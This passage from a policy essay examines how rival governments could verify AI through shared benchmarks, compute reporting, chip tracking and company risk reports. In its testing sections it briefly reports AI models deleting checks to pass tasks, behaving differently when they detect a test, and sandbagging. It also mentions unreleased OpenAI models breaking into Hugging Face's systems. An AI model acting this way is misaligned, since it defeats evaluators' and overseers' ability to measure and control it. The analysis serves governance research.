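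ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the two results as answering different questions. The standard set-up compares models on equal terms, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A government worried about misuse should care more about the adapted result, since a determined user will pick the best software available. But the company whose model is being tested then supplies part of the test set-up.

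Even within one set-up, the score depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. ARC Prize ran an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and oddly, the lowest came from the "low" setting rather than from no reasoning. In the adapted set-up, its lowest score was 96.7 percent.

Companies already argue over these choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the standard set-up, OpenAI replied that every benchmark also measures the technology around the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *GPT-6 Astra* gave a score of 99.9 percent with an adapted set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the same model had scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's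 own software.

Developers now want high test scores because they attract customers. If an agreement capped scores, developers would want lower ones and could use the same technical arguments in reverse. Banks had a similar incentive once they expected a minimum leverage ratio, so they fought over the definition of exposure.

### Other ways a score can mislead

A tonne of carbon dioxide was the same quantity in 2012 as in 1990, so Kyoto's parties could compare one year with another. AI tests, however, become less reliable over time. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes test questions, a model may reproduce memorized answers, a problem evaluators call *contamination*. A model may also find an answer online during the test, or pass a programming task by deleting the check it was supposed to satisfy. The network therefore recommends cutting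 off internet access where the test doesn't need it and searching the logs for cheating.

A test also stops being useful when the best models all score close to 100 percent, a condition known as *saturation*. On ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game test, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6 percent. Within a year, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent. The foundation now plans a fourth version for early 2027. Replacing the test lets researchers keep ranking models, but it would leave a treaty without a continuous series of measurements, because scores on the third and fourth versions are not directly comparable.

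Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The network advises evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions this, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. How to measure unspoken awareness is an open research question. Some models may also "sandbag", or perform below their ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warned users about sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra and found it very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This is one critic's judgement of one model, but both problems bear on the testing methods that governments rely on. The banks that shrank their balance sheets at the end of each quarter did so deliberately, whereas a model could distort its own test without anyone at the company intending it.

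The weakest part of these tests is the connection between a score and any harm. Warheads destroy cities and sulphur acidifies lakes, so counting either gives some measure of the danger, whereas success at unfamiliar puzzle games does no harm in itself. Even a high score on questions about viruses would not show that a novice with the model's help could produce a virus, because laboratory work also takes materials and manual skill. Evaluators can try to connect scores to harm with a *risk model*, an explicit account of how the measured ability could lead to real-world damage. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the use of risk models among the questions on which the network had not agreed by February 2026.

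### What a treaty would need

A protocol strict enough for a treaty would need secret questions that can be replaced. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models, already uses a protocol of this kind. Its testing policy requires the companies whose models it tests to agree not to retain the questions. The foundation also releases a new version of the test about once a year and compares scores on public and hidden questions for signs of a leak. It still calls its main set of questions "semi-private" because every test sends them to another organization's computers.

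Rivals would have much less trust in a promise to delete the test questions. If the test ran on the developer's computers, the questions could leak to the developer, and if it ran on the inspectors' computers, the inspectors could copy the model. The two sides might use a sealed machine that both had examined, but they would first have to agree on how to build it.

That difficulty disappears for downloadable models, since a foreign institute can run them itself. A foreign tester can test models offered only online with a customer's access, though the test questions may leak. ARC Prize's results page already includes models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Each government can therefore learn a lot about the other's released models without consent, just as satellites let it count missile silos. It cannot do this for unreleased models, where a warning would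 be most useful because it would come before anyone could use them.

The parties would also have to agree on how much effort testers put into elicitation. Identical prompts would be simple to write into a treaty but would favour the models they suited. It would probably be better to fix the marking scheme, the tools and a minimum budget of money and staff time, and let the testers adapt their prompts. The budget would need regular revision. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The testers should not work for the developer, who would have little reason to look hard for an ability that the treaty forbids.

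Scores near a limit need error bars. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the ceiling is 70 percent and a model scores 73. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about six points, so the model's true level might be above or below the ceiling. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about two points, and the violation is fairly clear. But writing 2,000 good questions, keeping them secret and replacing them every year would be a large job.

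This formula covers only the chance involved in which questions appear on the test. In the reading comprehension exercise, the American and British margins were each under half a point, yet the scores were more than nine points apart because the two teams used different prompts. A better protocol would have several teams test the model separately and report the spread of their results. ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, which may be acceptable for a public ranking but not for deciding whether someone has broken a treaty.

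When the teams' scores still differ, they can follow the procedure from the network's first exercise, in which the testers exchange code and logs and look for the cause together. They can prevent some disputes by *preregistration*, agreeing on the method and the form of the report before they see any results. When ARC Prize suspects cheating, its board consults a panel of outside academics and may strike out a score or bar the offender. A treaty would need a joint body with similar authority, and a rule on whether the company may release its model during a dispute. Without such a rule, whichever side gained from delay would have a reason to prolong the dispute, as the troop talks in Vienna showed.

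### What rivals could show each other

The Canadian institute has proposed what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sensitive material on hacking, and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing such material could help criminals and would contaminate the test.

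This is a reasonable line, but it would leave governments least able to check each other's work and settle disputes on the subjects that worry them most. The institutes settled their disagreement over arithmetic by reading full logs. School arithmetic problems are safe to share, but a log of a biological weapons test might contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep out of circulation.

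Both governments could first test the same downloadable model on harmless chemistry questions, share everything and resolve any differences. This would give each some evidence that the other's testers were competent. Each could then run the dangerous tests alone and report only a broad band, such as "below", "near" or "above" the ability of a trained specialist. The other government could not check that band, so the two would be reporting their most important results without verification.

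Sharing elicitation methods is also a problem, because a technique that draws out a model's full ability makes the model more useful, and a rival that learned it could apply it to its own models. Scores can be sensitive too. A low score in hacking may reveal a weakness, and Coe and Vaynman expected this kind of exposure to deter states from accepting monitoring.

### Good enough for a warning?

Supporters of common tests can reply that a warning does not need to be this precise. Leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by November one had scored either 70 or 100 percent. Governments could see that something important had changed without settling which number was right.

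This reply is largely correct, because most of the errors make a model look less capable than it is. Poor prompts, faulty test computers, early cut-offs and sandbagging all have this effect. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has an ability, while a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. This assumes, for high scores, that the questions were secret and the logs show no cheating. A warning relies on high scores, but a developer would comply with a ceiling by showing that its model scores below it, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

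Rough tests can still fail as warnings. If governments had set a warning threshold of 50 percent on the standard set-up, Gemini 4 Argon would have fallen a fifth of a point short, although it scored 97.5 percent with the adapted software. For warnings, testers should therefore use the strongest set-up they can find, even if that makes results somewhat harder to compare.

Timing is a bigger worry. On the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent for a model released in July to 62.7 percent for one released in early September. Annual reports, like those Kyoto's parties exchanged, could have missed the whole rise. Testers would need to see each important model before its release, and companies would have to give them time to finish.

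Governments would also have to decide beforehand what they must do when a model gets a high score. An automatic ban would be hard to defend because the link between scores and harm is weak. A high score could instead trigger slower and more expensive testing, such as a study of whether novices do better at a dangerous task with the model's help, and the release would have to wait for the results.

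## Reporting the computing power used for AI

Developers can report compute before they train a model, because they have to set aside chips and electricity for a large training run well in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as a reason for basing rules on compute. Evaluators can test a model only after it has been trained, so governments often learn what it can do only then or even after its release, when someone may already have misused or stolen it.

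Governments could ask companies, or each other, for four kinds of figure:

| Quantity | Who has the figures | What outsiders can learn without help |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train a model | The developer | A rough estimate, if the model's size and the amount of training data are public |
| Chips owned | The owner and the seller | Most large purchases |
| Location and power supply of data centres | The operator and the electricity company | The position and approximate size of large sites |
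| Operations used to run finished models | The company that runs them | Very little |

Existing laws rely mainly on the first figure, which is also one of the hardest for a rival to check.

### Estimating a training run

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and learns by predicting text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

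training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but about a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the 2023 US order and in California.

The formula counts all of a model's parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a small fraction of them for each one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the parameters and 4.5 × 10²⁴ with only those used for each token. The lower figure is closer to the work the chips did, and it is below the EU threshold.

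In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If 16,000 of them run for 66 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as in the first example. The two methods use different records, so an inspector could check one result against the other. A developer that understated its training data would also have to alter its chip logs to match.

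### Which operations count

For the EU threshold, developers add up the compute from everything they do to improve a model before release. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model then improves its mathematics by having it generate 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and training it on the best one trillion.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 36.0 × 10²⁴ |
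| Writing the solutions | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best solutions | 6 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 46.4 × 10²⁴ |

The rejected solutions count because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the tokens used in training would leave out most of the compute used for practice.

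The Commission excludes compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and separate models that grade answers. Excluding safety tests is sensible, since a company that had to count them would have a reason to run fewer. The exclusion for *distillation* is more troublesome. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one, and the compute that trained the large model does not count towards the small one's total.

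Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a 30-billion-parameter model. The small model's total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, but the small model may have acquired much of the large model's ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer could train a large model above a threshold, never release it, and sell only the small one.

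Modifying someone else's model raises a similar problem. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on the original developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. But according to Ansari, further training typically takes less than 1 percent of that compute.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the threshold. This accuracy is enough to decide which developers deserve attention. But a 30 percent error on New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have been 465 warheads, which neither side would have accepted.

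### What the law has required and what companies have filed

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, if they had fast enough internal connections. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes it as proof that governments can administer compute reporting, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to deceive. Even with that caveat, his conclusion seems generous, because the duty lasted only fifteen months and the government did not publish what companies had filed.

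The EU's reporting duty took effect in August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the duty to notify can arise during planning. The notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

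A model above the threshold normally counts as posing "systemic risk", so its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk even if the developer has not reported it. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, though the law allows it to protect trade secrets.

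Little is public about what companies have told the European Commission. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission document, says that the Commission's AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and discussed compliance with them, but it does not say how many notifications the office has received. The Commission gained the power to demand information and impose fines on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

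The AI Office has limited staff to examine the answers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) counts 34 people in the office's compliance team and 38 in its safety team. But the office can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers models that companies keep for themselves. Huxiu points out that the law's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the law. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models still in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agreement that required reporting only once a model was released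 would not have covered those models.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Huxiu notes that later training counts towards the total. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall under the EU's rules but not California's, even with its mathematics training included. An Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment.

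Ansari observes that the American order, the EU's law and Britain's voluntary arrangements rely on compute figures that companies supply. None of the three governments has set up an independent technical method to check those figures or to find training runs that companies left out.

### How to check a declaration

Suppose a government declares 500,000 advanced chips at twenty sites and says that companies used them for three large training runs. A rival would want to know whether the government had left out any chips or sites, and whether anyone had used the declared chips for anything besides those training runs.

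Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware-based methods by readiness. "Deployable" methods have working systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science. Methods that "require R&D" look technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the ratings for the methods that bear most directly on a declaration:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
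|---|---|---|
| Trade data | Roughly how many chips have moved between countries | Deployable |
| Registry of numbered chips | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Large computing sites | Deployable; near-term for telling AI from other computing |
| Physical inspection | The chips at a declared site | Deployable |
| Location checks using signal delays | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; secure hardware requires R&D |
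| Operation counters on chips | How much work each chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Whether all parties agreed to a run before it began | Speculative |

Sales and ownership records already account for most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

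Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate large data centres that together held about 15 percent of the chips. The search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would find more of them.

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100 chips draws some 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large water chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive exterior. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones.

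The next table combines these sizes with the time each site would need for a training run, assuming H100 chips working at 40 percent of their peak speed:

| Chips at the site | Visible by satellite? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
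| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

The second column is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government could perhaps hide 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI data centres. A 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night could come from an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where the operator cooperates. No one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

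Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it trained a secret model last month or served customers. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed for a year perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. A hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only about 8 percent of that, and a company could easily describe it as ordinary customer traffic.

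*Proof of training* is an attempt to solve this. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records the data used between copies. Inspectors then choose a short stretch of the training, repeat it and check whether they get the next copy. As with the missile lists under New START, the developer has to commit to its records before it knows which part the inspectors will choose. But the methods are not yet provably secure, and both sides would need to trust the computers that repeat the training.

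Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them too weak against someone determined to cheat. Better ones would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably still defeat the counter on a single chip. Ansari thinks this is acceptable if tampering with thousands of chips is impractical and leaves traces that inspectors can find.

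Location checks are further along. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

### Limits in four treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight, all from 2025, specify compute limits: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

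| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring begins | Training prohibited above | Computing speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate level | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

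The strictest prohibition starts at a thousandth of the compute that the most lenient one allows. Al Ramiah and Scher would prohibit the 400-billion-parameter model, while Miotti and Aguirre would allow it under a licence. They disagree about how dangerous such a model would be, so agreeing on how to count FLOP would not by itself settle whether to prohibit it.

Lower limits cover more models but are much harder to verify. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed Scher's limit in just over a month, and satellites would probably miss it, whereas exceeding the limit of 10²⁷ would take 100,000 chips about ten months. To catch small sites, Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which is far more intrusive than anything now in law.

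A limit on computing speed is easier to verify than a limit on total operations. Inspectors could check the 10¹⁹ ceiling, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s at peak speed, by counting connected chips, without finding out what those chips had done. New START's ceiling on launchers worked in much the same way. However, several sites, each below the ceiling, might work together on one model.

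### Compute as a treaty unit

Computing power depends on physical goods that few companies can make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. Three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Belfield compares this supply chain, where many steps have only one to three manufacturers, with civilian goods that could help make nuclear weapons, each of which has between 6 and 59. Governments that control these companies could track new chips from the factory, which would be much easier than searching for them later.

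This advantage may not last. Ansari estimates that chip-making could become less concentrated by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, which would weaken governments' power to require new features on chips. If developers started on operation counters in 2026, the counters would come into wide use between about 2031 and 2034. If governments delayed the work, the counters might be ready only as governments were losing the power to make manufacturers install them.

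Improvements in training methods are the most serious problem for a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at first will take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years. A site with 10,000 chips would then need nine days to train it instead of ten months, and a site with 1,000 chips would need three months. The amount of sulphur needed to cause harm didn't shrink in this way while governments negotiated emission limits.

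Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. This would keep regulators' attention on the leading developers, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to lower its limit. A treaty could schedule reviews or tie the limit to test results, though the second option would require rivals to agree on the tests as well.

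An AI model can be trained across several sites. A large run normally sends huge amounts of data between neighbouring chips, but newer methods require much less communication. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is not clear whether these methods can keep up with the best centralised training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they can, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

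Splitting a run also makes it easier to stay below a reporting threshold. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a calculation that its developers could in theory have hidden the run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Some bank customers avoid reporting rules in a similar way, by dividing a large cash deposit into small ones. Compute providers could detect split runs only by sharing information about their customers.

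*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, makes this worse. In the earlier example, most of the compute for mathematics practice went to writing solutions. Separate sites could write those solutions with little communication between them, and from outside the work looks much like answering customers' questions.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses after release. As ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, a finished model's score can depend heavily on how much reasoning the testers allow. Popular models also use a great deal of compute in operation. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote a trillion tokens a day, it would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP a day and match the compute of its main training run in 45 days. Governments could ask for a model's operating compute, but a high number might mean only that the model was popular.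 Ansari finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing compute at run time.

Tracking new chips from the factory would not account for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, but that the location of about a million might stay unknown. Two rivals that tried to agree on a baseline before accepting limits could get stuck, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did over troop numbers. An equal ceiling would avoid the argument about starting numbers, but each side would still worry that the other had an undeclared stock.

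Compute seems to be a good measure for deciding which developers should report and whose models governments should test first, because an error of 30 percent is tolerable there and regulators can move the threshold. It is less suitable as the only thing a lasting treaty limits. A limit on very large clusters is the most promising exception, at least while such clusters give their owners a clear advantage, because outsiders can see the sites and inspectors can count the chips.

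### The cost of telling a rival where the chips are

In a war, a rival could also use a list of data centres to choose which buildings to bomb, which power lines to cut and which networks to attack. Figures for chips and electricity would show which sites mattered most. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which would become more severe as armies and intelligence agencies came to depend on AI.

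Declaring large commercial sites would probably reveal little new, since a rival can already find many of them in satellite images and public documents. But American companies disclose a good deal about their data centres in building permits and statements to investors, so a country that publishes less would reveal more by declaring its sites. China would also have reason for caution because a complete list might reveal chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite American export controls, and help the United States cut off the supply.

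Live location checks would reveal more to a rival than a list would, because the rival could see whenever chips moved. Some designs would also let an outside authority slow down or disable chips that failed a check. Ansari expects many governments to refuse this, since it would give the countries that make chips power over everyone else's computing.

Governments could reduce the exposure by disclosing in steps. They might begin with national totals and the sites that satellites can already see. Each government could then hand over an encrypted entry for every other site and supply the key only when inspectors chose that entry. The rival would see the details of only a few sites, and the government could not change the list afterwards. This method would expose false entries but not sites that the government had never listed.

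Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive places where possible, so that inspectors can visit a data centre without learning other secrets. That would not help where the computing itself is secret. If the parties exempted military data centres, either could move a prohibited training run into one, but including them would require each party to open some of its most closely guarded buildings to the other's inspectors.

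## Published risk reports from AI companies

Several AI companies already publish reports on the dangers of their models. Some report voluntarily, and the European Union and California now require certain reports. If disclosure alone makes developers more careful, the effect should appear first at these companies.

### Thirty-nine questions from the G7

The scheme backed by the most countries began at the 2023 Hiroshima summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a framework through which companies report how they follow it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines the first round of reports.

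Companies answer 39 questions, ranging from how they identify risks to how they label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, does not certify or endorse the companies. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. Chinese companies are therefore not eligible.

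By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Many were not frontier developers. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses. Unlike earlier researchers, they also sought out organisations that had chosen not to report. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is a good source of complaints and suggestions but cannot show how common each one is.

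The clearest benefits were internal. Writing a report helped companies assign responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together, much as preparing climate inventories helped ministries in developing countries. Companies also hoped to improve their reputation with customers and recruits, and business customers could use the reports to choose a supplier.

The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third of them relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change. Most did not clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned to do, and few included figures such as error rates. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller companies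 and referred readers to documents they had already published.

The questions were part of the problem. One question reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and the company's whole answer is "yes".

The Hiroshima framework has rules for what companies report but almost none for how they measure it. Suppose two companies both report that they test whether their models can help people make biological weapons. One pays virologists to work with the model for two months, and the other gives it a 50-question quiz in an afternoon. Both reports would be true, but a reader could not tell from them how different the tests were.

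Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures, setting minimum expectations for some answers, and marking which parts an outsider had audited. They also recognized that companies might resist because a fair comparison would expose the weaker ones. In a voluntary scheme, those companies can stop reporting.

The framework also did not tell companies whether to write for customers choosing a chatbot, researchers or government officials, though each group needs different information. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report.

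### Legal duties in Europe and California

Under European law, developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission's AI Office that it has another adequate way of complying.

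Each signatory writes a safety framework that defines, among other things, which risks it would consider unacceptable. For each new model, it sends the AI Office a report on the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the public sees at most a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to companies that exceed a compute threshold and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,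 in a single incident.

| | EU law and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 working days later if the company first sends an interim report | To the public by release |
| Report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
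| Must the company reduce risk? | Yes | Only as its own framework promises |
| Must it hold back a model? | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable or the Commission orders it to | Only if its own framework promises this |

The last two rows come closest to binding limits. In Europe the law itself requires risk reduction, but each signatory proposes its own definition of unacceptable risk, so much depends on how firmly the AI Office challenges those definitions. California requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which lets the state enforce a promise that was voluntary, but it does not set a safety standard. The developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

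An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which requires reporting instead. The Paris climate talks ended similarly, with compulsory reporting but no binding limits on emissions.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million under the Californian rules and $1.5 billion under the European ones.

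SB 53's incident rule is also narrower than it looks. A company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If no one is killed or injured, it must report only if a catastrophe happened or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not have met any of these conditions.

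Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has mainly requested information. California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, but no penalty under either law appears to have become public by early December. A dispute over the meaning of OpenAI's own framework shows how hard a case might be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

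### Assessors inside the companies

The AI Office and Californians both read reports that companies write about themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders examine some of the evidence behind such reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who have seen the unpublished material can publish their conclusions.

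Earlier outside testers had worked under tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms under which testers had to submit their publications to the company for written approval. The new agreements give assessors more freedom, to varying degrees:

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with company laptops and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in set categories |
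| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

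*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among Anthropic's redaction categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within the categories.

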